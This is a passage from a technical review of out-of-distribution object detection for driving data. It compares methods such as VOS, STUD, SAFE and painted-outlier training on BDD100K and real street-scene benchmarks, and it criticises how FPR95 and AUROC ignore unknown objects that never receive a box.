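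The video version has four times as many training images as the single-image version but shows far fewer streets. Its 273,406 frames, labelled at five per second, come from only about 1,400 videos of 40 seconds each, whereas each single image comes from a different video.

The difference in classes also affects the scores. The least familiar 5% of known detections determine the threshold for FPR95. Traffic lights and signs, which are often tiny in the frame, count as known objects only in the VOS experiment.

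These choices strongly affect the scores of methods that appear in both experiments. With the same backbone and with COCO as the source of unknown objects, the energy score of an ordinary detector had an FPR95 of 60.06% in the VOS experiment and 78.36% in the STUD experiment. CSI, which trains the detector to tell objects from rotated copies of themselves, had 47.10% and 69.38%. Changing the experiment moved each method's score by about 20 points, far more than the eight-point difference between VOS and STUD.

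The order reverses when each method is measured against its own baseline. STUD cut the energy score's FPR95 by 26 points, and VOS cut it by 16. This comparison isn't fair either, because STUD's baseline was much worse and left more room to improve. The STUD experiments don't compare against VOS, even though STUD borrows VOS's loss, so they don't show which kind of outlier works better on driving data.

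### VOS and its competitors on single images

These are the main results from the VOS experiment. Wilson and colleagues added the rows for nearest neighbours, ViM and SAFE, which all compute scores from a trained detector without retraining it. ViM combines the region feature with the class scores. The backbone is ResNet-50 unless the row lists a different one.

| Method | FPR95 on COCO / OpenImages (%) | AUROC on COCO / OpenImages (%) | mAP (%) |
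|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 80.94 / 79.04 | 75.87 / 77.38 | 31.2 |
| Energy score | 60.06 / 54.97 | 77.48 / 79.60 | 31.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 57.66 / 60.16 | 84.92 / 86.88 | 31.2 |
| ViM | 54.58 / 53.80 | 87.17 / 86.49 | – |
| Nearest neighbours | 47.28 / 44.50 | 87.45 / 88.37 | – |
| CSI | 47.10 / 37.06 | 84.09 / 87.99 | 30.6 |
| VOS | 44.27 / 35.54 | 86.87 / 88.52 | 31.3 |
| VOS, RegNetX | 36.61 / 27.24 | 89.08 / 92.13 | 32.5 |
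| SAFE | 32.56 / 16.04 | 88.96 / 94.64 | – |
| SAFE, RegNetX | 21.69 / 13.98 | 93.91 / 95.97 | – |

VOS improves on the energy score of an ordinary detector. FPR95 falls by 16 points on COCO and 19 on OpenImages, AUROC rises by about nine points on both, and mAP stays the same. These gains are larger than those on Pascal VOC.

VOS improves only slightly on CSI, the best earlier method. It beat CSI by 2.8 points of FPR95 on COCO and 1.5 on OpenImages, but its results varied by about two points between runs. The reduction of "up to 9.36%" in the VOS paper's abstract is the gap between VOS and the energy score on Pascal VOC. VOS also has a practical advantage over CSI, because CSI lowered mAP by 0.6 points.

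The nearest-neighbour score is a more serious competitor to VOS because it needs no training. Its AUROC was slightly higher than that of VOS on COCO and slightly lower on OpenImages, but both differences were well within the spread of VOS runs. VOS had a better FPR95 by nine points on OpenImages and by three points on COCO, though the COCO difference is doubtful. Wilson and colleagues chose the best nearest-neighbour setting they observed, which makes its results look slightly better. Even so, switching to a different score on an existing detector gives most of the improvement that VOS adds to the energy score on BDD100K.

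The results for Mahalanobis distance show why it helps to report both AUROC and FPR95. Its AUROC was within two points of VOS's, but its FPR95 was 13 points worse on COCO and 25 points worse on OpenImages. A small group of known objects with very large distances would produce this pattern. Such a group barely affects AUROC but raises FPR95, because the threshold must be far enough out to accept most of the group. Heavy tails in the features, like those researchers have measured in image classifiers, would create such a group.

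Replacing ResNet-50 with RegNetX lowered the FPR95 of VOS by about eight points on both test sets. Du and colleagues compare this version with competitors that all use ResNet-50, and they give no energy baseline for RegNetX, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from the virtual outliers. In the STUD experiments, RegNetX alone lowered the energy score's FPR95 on COCO from 78.36% to 64.79%, which suggests that the backbone matters a lot.

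SAFE had the best result in every column. With ResNet-50, its FPR95 was 12 points lower than that of VOS on COCO and nearly 20 points lower on OpenImages. Its AUROC was six points higher on OpenImages but only two points higher on COCO, a gap of about one standard deviation of the VOS result. When the training data was Pascal VOC, SAFE had a much lower AUROC than VOS on COCO, so SAFE seems better suited to driving data. According to Wilson and colleagues, SAFE would have beaten VOS on BDD100K with almost any strength of image alteration between 1 and 20, so careful tuning doesn't explain its lead.

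SAFE's results may also be less stable than they look. Its standard deviations come from five restarts of the small classifier on top of one fixed detector, while those for VOS come from three runs that each retrain the detector.

### STUD and Flow Feature Synthesis on video

In the STUD experiment, the second source of unknown objects is nuImages, a driving dataset recorded with different cameras. Each cell gives FPR95 and then AUROC, in percent. The Gram matrix score, in the third row, measures how closely the correlations between a detector's features match those from training.

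| Method | ResNet-50, COCO | ResNet-50, nuImages | RegNetX, COCO | RegNetX, nuImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 78.36 / 73.75 | 86.02 / 67.08 | 64.79 / 78.78 | 81.62 / 69.43 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 63.06 / 79.95 | 79.02 / 68.94 | 54.02 / 82.38 | 79.85 / 75.48 |
| Gram matrices | 68.78 / 66.13 | 82.60 / 71.56 | 63.96 / 67.56 | 63.61 / 67.47 |
| CSI | 69.38 / 80.85 | 80.06 / 72.59 | 52.98 / 83.57 | 80.00 / 74.91 |
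| STUD | 52.18 / 85.67 | 77.57 / 75.67 | 52.51 / 84.03 | 79.75 / 76.55 |
| Flow Feature Synthesis | – | – | – | 76.68 / 77.53 |

STUD's strongest result is in the first column, where its FPR95 is 10.9 points below that of Mahalanobis distance. This lead depends on the backbone. With RegNetX, the other methods improved by 5 to 16 points but STUD did not improve, which left it 1.5 points ahead of Mahalanobis distance and half a point ahead of CSI.

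On nuImages, STUD led Mahalanobis distance in FPR95 by 1.5 points with ResNet-50 and by 0.1 points with RegNetX. STUD's standard deviation with ResNet-50 was 3.0 points, twice the size of its lead. Its AUROC lead with ResNet-50 was clearer, at about three points over CSI. The FPR95 lead also depends on STUD's loss weight, since a slightly higher or lower weight would have put STUD behind both Mahalanobis distance and CSI.

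Kumar and colleagues tested Flow Feature Synthesis (FFS) on BDD100K video with nuImages as the only out-of-distribution dataset. It beat STUD by three points of FPR95 and one point of AUROC, but it also had a much higher mAP, 36.2% compared with 32.3%. Training on outliers has barely changed mAP in the other successful methods, so the four-point difference suggests that the FFS detector was better trained. It is hard to attribute the improvement over STUD to the flow without knowing how well the energy score worked on the same detector before outlier training.

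The table lists an unusually low FPR95 of 63.61% for Gram matrices on nuImages with RegNetX, 13 points below FFS and 16 below STUD. Every other method in that column is near 80%, so the figure could be a misprint. If it is correct, Gram matrices rejected the most unknown detections on nuImages without any retraining, even though their AUROC was among the lowest. Kumar and colleagues left both Gram matrices and Mahalanobis distance out of their comparison.

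### Unfamiliar objects or unfamiliar scenes

With ResNet-50, all nine methods in the STUD paper had a higher FPR95 on nuImages than on COCO. This affects how to interpret all the results above, because nuImages is the only one of the three test sets that shows what a car's camera would see.

An obvious explanation is that COCO and OpenImages differ from BDD100K in much more than their objects. The known objects in the test all come from dashcam footage, while the unknown objects come from general photographs with different lenses, distances, lighting and backgrounds. A score that only separated dashcam footage from other photographs would reach an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of 0% on this test. But it would be useless in a car, where an unknown object, such as a moose, appears in the same frame as known vehicles.

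A region feature can carry information about the scene as well as the object, because the convolutional layers mix in pixels from outside the box. A box around a plate on a kitchen table also contains indoor light and a shallow focus that no BDD100K object has.

Montoya and colleagues compared the images' CLIP features and found that BDD100K is farther from its COCO and OpenImages test sets than Pascal VOC is from its own. They therefore call the BDD100K test sets "farther", beyond the "near" and "far" sets they made for Pascal VOC.

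If some scores respond to the scene, they should improve when the known objects come from streets and the unknown ones still come from COCO. This table compares the AUROC of five scores on ordinary ResNet-50 detectors, using the figures of Du and colleagues and of Wilson and colleagues:

| Score | Known objects from Pascal VOC (%) | Known objects from BDD100K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 83.45 | 75.87 |
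| Energy score | 83.69 | 77.48 |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.07 | 87.45 |
| ViM | 71.94 | 87.17 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.25 | 84.92 |

The two outlier scores that use only the class scores got worse by six to eight points. Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which use the region feature directly, improved by 26 and 15 points. This is roughly what one would expect if features reflect the change of scene and class scores mostly don't. It could also explain why Mahalanobis distance does reasonably well on BDD100K, though it failed almost completely on Pascal VOC. Pascal VOC and COCO are both collections of everyday photographs, so the scene does little to distinguish them.

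The unknown objects are also less like the known ones on BDD100K, since a giraffe looks more like a horse than a bus. This could help the feature-based scores too, although the energy score should then have improved as well, and it did not.

The 2025 retest by Montoya and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They tested the released detectors, both ordinary and VOS-trained, along with two newer architectures, YOLOv8 and the transformer-based RT-DETR. They also removed images that contained known objects, leaving 1,873 of the 1,880 COCO images and 1,695 of the 1,761 OpenImages ones. On average across architectures, scores based on the last features or on an intermediate layer identified wrong detections better on the BDD100K test sets than on those for Pascal VOC.

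The methods that mix features with class scores performed worse as the images became less similar. This seems to conflict with the 15-point gain above for ViM, which belongs to this group. But the other three methods in the group, ASH, DICE and ReAct, adjust the features or weights and then compute an energy from the class scores, so they probably behave more like the energy score than like ViM.

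The newer detectors were not much better at basic object detection on BDD100K. RT-DETR reached an mAP of 33.3%, compared with 31.2% for the ordinary Faster R-CNN, although it led by more than 20 points on Pascal VOC. On YOLOv8, Montoya and colleagues could test only scores computed from the class outputs, because the network has no separate feature vector for each box. The methods that benefit most from BDD100K and the original form of VOS therefore cannot be used on YOLOv8, one of the most widely used fast detectors.

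#### A detector trained on animals

Scene change cannot be the whole reason nuImages is hard. The STUD paper also covers detectors trained on YouTube-VIS, whose 40 classes are mostly animals. Street scenes should differ more from that training data than COCO photographs do, so if scene change were the whole reason, nuImages would be the easier test for these detectors.

All nine methods had a lower AUROC on nuImages than on COCO, with both backbones. With ResNet-50, the energy score's AUROC fell from 70.58% on COCO to 59.05% on nuImages. STUD came closest to doing better on nuImages, with a slightly better FPR95 (76.93%, compared with 79.82% on COCO), but its AUROC was still four points lower.

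Something about nuImages itself must therefore be difficult. Its unknown objects may be small or far away, so that their features contain little detail. The test images may also still contain known objects. They are supposed to have no vehicles or people, which is hard to ensure in street scenes, and if a detector correctly found a distant car, the detection would count as an error. Montoya and colleagues found such leftover objects in the COCO and OpenImages test sets but did not examine nuImages.

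The size of the drop also does not distinguish the methods consistently across backbones. For BDD100K detectors with ResNet-50, moving from COCO to nuImages lowered AUROC by 11 points for Mahalanobis distance and 7 for the energy score, as the scene explanation would suggest. With RegNetX, the energy score dropped more, by 9 points compared with 7 for Mahalanobis distance.

A direct test would be to show a BDD100K detector photographs of cars and buses from COCO. These are known objects in unfamiliar scenes, so a score that flagged them as unknown would be responding to the scene. SAFE would be the most interesting method to test, because it has the best figures on COCO and OpenImages but Wilson and colleagues did not try it on nuImages.

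### What an FPR95 of 44% means for a car

If a car used the VOS detector with ResNet-50 and the benchmark's threshold, the detector would flag as unknown 56 of every 100 boxes it drew on images like those from COCO. The other 44 would keep their labels, so the car's software would receive labels such as "pedestrian" or "truck" for objects that are something else. The danger depends on the label, since the car would probably still brake for a deer labelled as a pedestrian but might not for one labelled as a traffic sign.

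The same threshold wrongly flags 5% of detections on ordinary road images. Ilyas and colleagues used 2,000 BDD100K images containing 22,202 labelled known objects, about 11 per image. With ten such objects per frame and independent errors, the detector would raise at least one false alarm in 40% of frames. At ten frames per second, it would average five false alarms per second.

Unknown objects are rare, which makes most alarms false. Say that one detection in 1,000 is an unknown object. Out of 100,000 detections:

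- 100 are unknown objects, and the detector flags 56 of them.
- 99,900 are known objects, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.

Only about one alarm in 90 would be for an unknown object. Even a perfect FPR95 of 0% would raise this only to one in 51, because the 4,995 false alarms would remain. The 95% threshold is convenient for comparing methods, but no car could use it to decide when to brake. A usable system would have to accept perhaps 99.9% of known objects, and at that threshold it would miss more than 44% of unknown ones. Neither the VOS paper nor the STUD paper reports the miss rate at that threshold.

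A car's camera would capture the same moose in many frames, so the detector would have more than one chance to flag it. These extra chances help less than their number suggests, because neighbouring frames are so similar that a detector that fails on one will often fail on the next.

FPR95 is the share of a detector's boxes on unknown objects that pass as known, and VOS changes how many of these boxes the detector draws. Du and colleagues report that their BDD100K detector produced 25% more boxes on unknown objects than an ordinary one. Under the energy score on COCO, 60 of every 100 such boxes from the ordinary detector pass as known. If the 25% increase holds there, VOS would draw 125 boxes, of which 55 would pass. FPR95 would fall by about a quarter, from 60% to 44%, but the number of mislabelled objects would fall by only about 8%. The extra boxes are useful when VOS flags them, since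 the car can use a flagged box as a sign that something is there.

### VOS on real street scenes in 2026

BDD100K with COCO never shows a detector a known and an unknown object in the same picture. Ilyas and colleagues (2026) tested VOS on images that do. They retrained it on nuImages, this time as the source of known objects, and ran it on three sets of street scenes with real obstacles and animals. FPR95 and AUROC need separate images for known and unknown objects, so they measured average precision for the unknown objects instead, averaged over several overlap thresholds:

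| Detector | RoadObstacle (%) | RoadAnomaly (%) | LostAndFound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector, every box counted as unknown | 11.3 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| VOS | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Trained on objects painted into street scenes | 47.6 | 25.2 | 29.8 |

VOS did worse than an ordinary detector that doesn't distinguish known objects from unknown ones. It also found fewer unknown objects on all three sets, and on RoadObstacle it found only 2.9% of them.

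The comparison disadvantages VOS in one respect, because the ordinary detector gets credit for every box on an unknown object, whatever label it gave, while VOS gets credit only if it also flags the box. VOS made far fewer false alarms. On RoadAnomaly, 11% of its alarms were correct, compared with 6% for the ordinary detector, and on LostAndFound 27% were correct, compared with 12%. Its uncertainty score therefore separates known and unknown objects to some extent in real street scenes, but the larger problem is that there are few boxes for it to score.

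The third detector learned to draw boxes around the objects painted into its nuImages training scenes. It also started from weights trained on COCO, a dataset with labelled animals, but this gave it only a minor advantage. In a separate series of runs with the same kind of detector, average precision without painted outliers was 12.0%, 2.4% and 5.2% on the three sets. Painting outliers into a quarter of the images that would normally receive them raised it to 46.4%, 26.1% and 29.9%, and lowered mAP on the known classes by only 0.4 points.

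These experiments also show that matching cameras matters when the unknown objects are real. LostAndFound was recorded in the same country and with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes, another driving dataset. Adding Cityscapes images to the training set raised average precision on LostAndFound by 3.3 and 4.3 points for two larger detectors, but lowered it by 1.3 points for the ResNet-50 version. Also adding BDD100K, whose cameras differ from those of every test set, brought only about one more point.

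## What the benchmark counts and what it misses

VOS detected few of the unknown objects in real street scenes, although its FPR95 and AUROC on BDD100K were good. Both results can be true because the benchmark that Du and colleagues introduced scores only predicted boxes, so an object that never gets a box doesn't affect either metric.

### The counting rule

The benchmark counts only boxes that pass the detector's confidence threshold, which is 0.40 for the ordinary BDD100K detector. Every such box on an image from the known dataset counts as known, and every one on a COCO or OpenImages image counts as an error that the score should flag. The evaluator never checks whether a box covers an object.

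A good FPR95 does not mean that a detector finds unknown objects. Suppose a detector trained on BDD100K is given a photograph of two camels and draws one box, labelled "car", around a rock behind them. If the uncertainty score flags that box, the detector has a perfect result for this photograph, even though it missed both camels. Montoya and colleagues illustrate this with a similar case, also involving camels.

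The results are based on fewer unknown boxes than the size of the datasets suggests. Lee and colleagues counted 206,339 boxes from the ordinary detector on BDD100K's test images, but only 2,382 on the COCO images and 1,312 on the OpenImages images.

The rule also pools boxes of every size, which can hide where the false alarms occur. Lee and colleagues tested a Mahalanobis score from the last stage of the backbone, with a single threshold meant to flag about 5% of known boxes. On BDD100K, the share it flagged ranged from 0% to 36.6%, depending on the size of the box and whether it touched the edge of the image. Comparing each box only with known boxes of the same kind narrowed the range to 2.6–5.3% and cut the average FPR95 from 38.8% to 22.0%. A car needs to recognise small, distant vehicles and vehicles entering the frame, so an average of 5% could be misleading if the false alarms fall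 mostly on them.

### Known objects and empty images

The counting rule works only if the OOD images contain no known objects. Otherwise, a correctly labelled pedestrian counts as an error. Du and colleagues say they checked the images by hand, but Montoya and colleagues found 106 images with people or parts of people, 142 with dining tables and four with other known classes.

Dining tables are a known class only in Pascal VOC, so for BDD100K the problem is limited to people. The people left in the test images probably did little to worsen VOS's published BDD100K results, since its FPR95 was slightly worse when Montoya and colleagues re-tested it without the images containing them.

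Images without any boxes are a much larger problem. These are the shares of OOD images on which each detector made no prediction above its threshold:

| Known classes / OOD images | Ordinary detector (%) | VOS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K / OpenImages | 59.23 | 53.72 |
| BDD100K / COCO | 45.27 | 40.43 |
| Pascal VOC / OpenImages | 27.43 | 24.08 |
| Pascal VOC / COCO | 35.81 | 32.58 |

For BDD100K with OpenImages, the published scores therefore cover fewer than half of the images. In every row, VOS leaves fewer images without any boxes than the ordinary detector does. The benchmark does not count this, and the extra boxes could worsen VOS's FPR95 if they are hard to flag as outliers.

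### Recall, precision and open-set error

To measure what happens to the objects themselves, Montoya and colleagues borrowed metrics from open-set detection. These compare the boxes with labelled unknown objects, and a box must overlap an object by at least 0.5 to count as covering it. Suppose the test images contain 20 labelled animals and the detector draws eight boxes:

| | Covers an animal | Covers no labelled object |
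|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unknown | 2 | 3 |
| Accepted as known | 1 | 2 |

- Unknown recall is the share of unknown objects that the detector both locates and flags. Here it is 2/20, or 10%.
- Unknown precision is the share of flagged boxes that cover an unknown object, which is 2/5, or 40%.
- Normalized open-set error is the share of unknown objects that the detector locates but takes for a known class, which is 1/20, or 5%.

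No box covers the other 17 animals, 85% of the total. FPR95 would be 3/8, or 37.5%, and would stay the same with 200 animals instead of 20.

The table below gives the results for BDD100K. Each cell lists the COCO figure, then the OpenImages figure. The last column is 100% minus the sum of recall and open-set error.

| Detector and score | Unknown recall (%) | Unknown precision (%) | Open-set error (%) | Not located (%) |
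|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector, energy | 3.0 / 3.4 | 22.9 / 22.1 | 2.0 / 0.6 | 95 / 96 |
| VOS, energy | 4.7 / 5.6 | 26.7 / 26.2 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 94 / 94 |
| VOS, intermediate-layer score | 6.0 / 6.3 | 23.5 / 21.8 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 94 / 94 |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis distance | 25.0 / 14.9 | 33.0 / 12.4 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 75 / 85 |

VOS finds and flags over 50% more unknown objects than the ordinary detector with the energy score, but it still misses about 94% of them. Its low open-set error is less reassuring than it looks, because a detector that drew no boxes would have an open-set error of zero.

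A better uncertainty score can barely improve VOS's recall. The third row shows the VOS detector with its energy score replaced by one computed from an intermediate layer of the network. This raised AUROC on COCO from 84.8% to 96.6%, a large gain for this benchmark, but recall rose by only 1.3 points. The new score flags nearly every unknown object that VOS locates, so any further gain in recall has to come from drawing more boxes. RT-DETR, a newer detector trained without virtual outliers, locates several times as many unknown objects on COCO.

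VOS handles the unknown objects it locates better than its FPR95 suggests. On COCO it locates 6.5% of the labelled unknown objects and mistakes 1.8% for known classes, so about 28% of those it locates pass as known. In the same re-test, 49.1% of all its boxes on those images passed as known. The difference comes from boxes that do not cover a labelled unknown object, which make up roughly four-fifths of all boxes, an estimate based on the precision and FPR95 figures combined. FPR95 on this benchmark therefore mostly measures how a detector handles boxes on background, parts of objects and unlabelled objects.

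#### Unknown objects that resemble known ones

For Pascal VOC, Montoya and colleagues divided the unknown objects into "near" ones, which resemble a known class as a zebra resembles a horse, and "far" ones. Each cell gives unknown recall and then open-set error:

| Unknown objects | Ordinary detector, energy (%) | VOS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | 24.8 / 16.0 | 24.6 / 20.5 |
| COCO, far | 9.9 / 9.8 | 11.3 / 9.6 |
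| OpenImages, near | 15.2 / 18.1 | 12.8 / 22.3 |
| OpenImages, far | 6.6 / 5.8 | 7.1 / 6.3 |

Both detectors locate near objects, which resemble a training class, much more often than far ones, presumably because a zebra looks enough like a horse for the detector to draw a box around it. That resemblance also makes the detector more likely to mistake the zebra for a horse.

VOS did worse than the ordinary detector on near objects. In COCO, it located more of them but labeled the additional ones as known classes, so its open-set error was 4.5 points higher while its recall was the same. On OpenImages, VOS had lower recall and higher error. Yet its AUROC was about three points higher on both near sets. These figures come from one released checkpoint of each detector, so small differences may not be reliable, but they show that AUROC can improve while a detector mislabels more unknown objects.

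Montoya and colleagues found moderate correlations between the old measures and most of the new ones across all their detectors, scores and datasets, with absolute values between 0.56 and 0.70. AUROC and FPR95 had no correlation with unknown precision. A method's rank on the original benchmark therefore gives some indication of how many unknown objects it will find, but not of how often the detections it flags as unknown will be correct.

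### What VOS was meant to do

Du and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. In an appendix to the VOS paper, they say they want predicted boxes to be trustworthy, meaning that anything the detector reports as a known object should be one. By that standard, missing a camel entirely is a limitation of the underlying detector, which VOS leaves largely unchanged.

Along with the 25% increase in boxes on unknown objects, they report that VOS rejected 63% more unknown objects than the ordinary detector. The later audit found a similar improvement, with VOS's recall 57% higher than the ordinary detector's on COCO and 65% higher on OpenImages. The improvement is real, but the ordinary detector's recall was very low to begin with.

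Du and colleagues note that the number of ignored objects depends heavily on the confidence threshold and on non-maximum suppression, so they compare VOS with an ordinary detector under the same settings. Montoya and colleagues agree that lowering the confidence threshold could reveal more unknown objects. It would also let through more low-confidence boxes on everything else, so a fair test would have to report false alarms too.

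VOS had a higher recall under a different test procedure, perhaps because of a looser confidence threshold. *Towards Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis* reports 9.9% for VOS with BDD100K and COCO. VOS's recall was 18.4% for large objects but only 3.4% for small ones. SIREN and Flow Feature Synthesis had almost the same overall recall, at 10.5% and 10.3%, so changing how a detector learns to score its boxes made little difference to how many unknown objects it found. The paper's own class-free detector reached 15.9%.

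Incomplete labels are another reason to treat the open-set figures with caution. If VOS correctly flags a lamp that nobody labelled, the lamp counts as a false alarm. The precision of about 26% is therefore probably an underestimate. AUROC and FPR95 avoid this problem because they don't use object labels, and Montoya and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of measure.

COCO and OpenImages also contain many household items, so some of the missed objects are things a driving system can safely ignore, such as a fork on a plate. The 94% is strong evidence that VOS does not find unfamiliar objects in general, but it is not an estimate of how many road hazards a car would miss.

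### Teaching the detector to find unknown objects

Ilyas and colleagues address the missing boxes directly with the objects they paint into street scenes. Their method, first posted in March 2026, uses seven known classes from nuImages and has four steps:

1. ChatGPT lists 90 objects that would be unusual in a street, such as a penguin, a sofa or a vacuum cleaner.
2. Stable Diffusion paints one of them over a known object or onto an empty stretch of road.
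3. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt describes, looks for the new object. If it finds the object, it supplies a tight box. If it finds the original kind of object instead, the method restores the original picture and label. If it finds nothing, the method discards the box.
4. An ordinary detector trains on the edited images, with one extra class for all the painted objects.

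The result is 10,702 images with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 painted ones. At test time, the detector needs no separate uncertainty score because "unknown" is one of the classes it can predict.

A virtual outlier enters the network only at the last layer, so it can train the detector to classify a region but not to find one. A painted object is in the image from the start, and the detector is penalized for failing to draw a box around it.

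The difference is clear in the share of unknown objects that each detector found in real street scenes:

| Detector | RoadObstacle (%) | RoadAnomaly (%) | LostAndFound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector, every box counted as unknown | 25.5 | 60.9 | 28.7 |
| VOS | 2.9 | 39.8 | 17.3 |
| Trained on painted objects | 85.2 | 57.3 | 64.6 |

On RoadAnomaly, the ordinary detector found slightly more objects but made 6,772 false alarms, compared with 1,222 for the detector trained on painted objects.

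Ilyas and colleagues also tested their method on OoDIS, a benchmark that scores each unknown object in a street scene separately. For this they added Cityscapes to the training data. The table gives average precision for the unknown objects:

| Method | RoadObstacle (%) | RoadAnomaly (%) | Fishyscapes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS, which groups uncertain pixels into objects | 8.1 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
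| Grounding DINO with text prompts, not retrained | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Painted objects, DINO-DETR with ResNet-50 | 48.8 | 26.9 | 35.3 |
| Painted objects, DINO-DETR with Swin-L | 57.6 | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| Painted objects, Grounding DINO | 55.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

The prompted version of Grounding DINO is a strong competitor because it was pretrained on large collections of images and text. The ResNet-50 detector barely beat it on RoadObstacle. Training Grounding DINO on painted objects improved all three results by 7 to 17 points, so this training provides a benefit that text prompts alone do not.

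#### Why unlabelled objects matter

One ablation by Ilyas and colleagues helps to explain why ordinary detectors overlook unknown objects. Removing 20 of the 90 kinds of painted object from the training images lowered the ResNet-50 detector's average precision on RoadAnomaly from 26.0% to 25.8%, while leaving them in without labels lowered it to 20.0%.

The detector performed much worse when its training images contained these objects unlabelled than when they didn't contain them at all. This supports the view that detectors learn to treat unlabelled objects as background.

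The 20 kinds were the ones that also appear in the test sets, so the first result shows that the method does not depend much on having painted the same kinds of objects it is tested on. Without them, the ResNet-50 detector lost at most 1.5 points on any test set. Grounding DINO lost 3.6 points on LostAndFound, but it lost 4.1 when 20 kinds that appear in no test set were removed instead, which suggests that variety matters more than overlap.

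#### Limits of the method

Painted objects need accurate labels. When the detector trained on the original painting regions instead of Grounding DINO's tighter boxes, average precision on RoadObstacle fell from 46.9% to 1.3%. The generator also painted another car in place of 1,307 of the 9,952 cars it was supposed to replace with something else. Restoring the original pictures and labels raised average precision for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

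The detector's mean average precision on the known classes also fell, from 40.8% to 38.8%, with the largest losses for bicycles (3.5 points) and trailers (3.2 points). Both classes are rare, and painting over some of their examples made them rarer. Buses are also rare, but the method never painted over them, and their average precision fell by only 0.7 points.

False alarms remain common. About half of the detector's alarms were correct on RoadObstacle, a third on LostAndFound and a quarter on RoadAnomaly. Objects that appear small, such as a moose far down the road, are also still difficult to detect. The ResNet-50 version trained with Cityscapes had an average precision of 60.9% for large objects on RoadAnomaly but only 3.7% for small ones.
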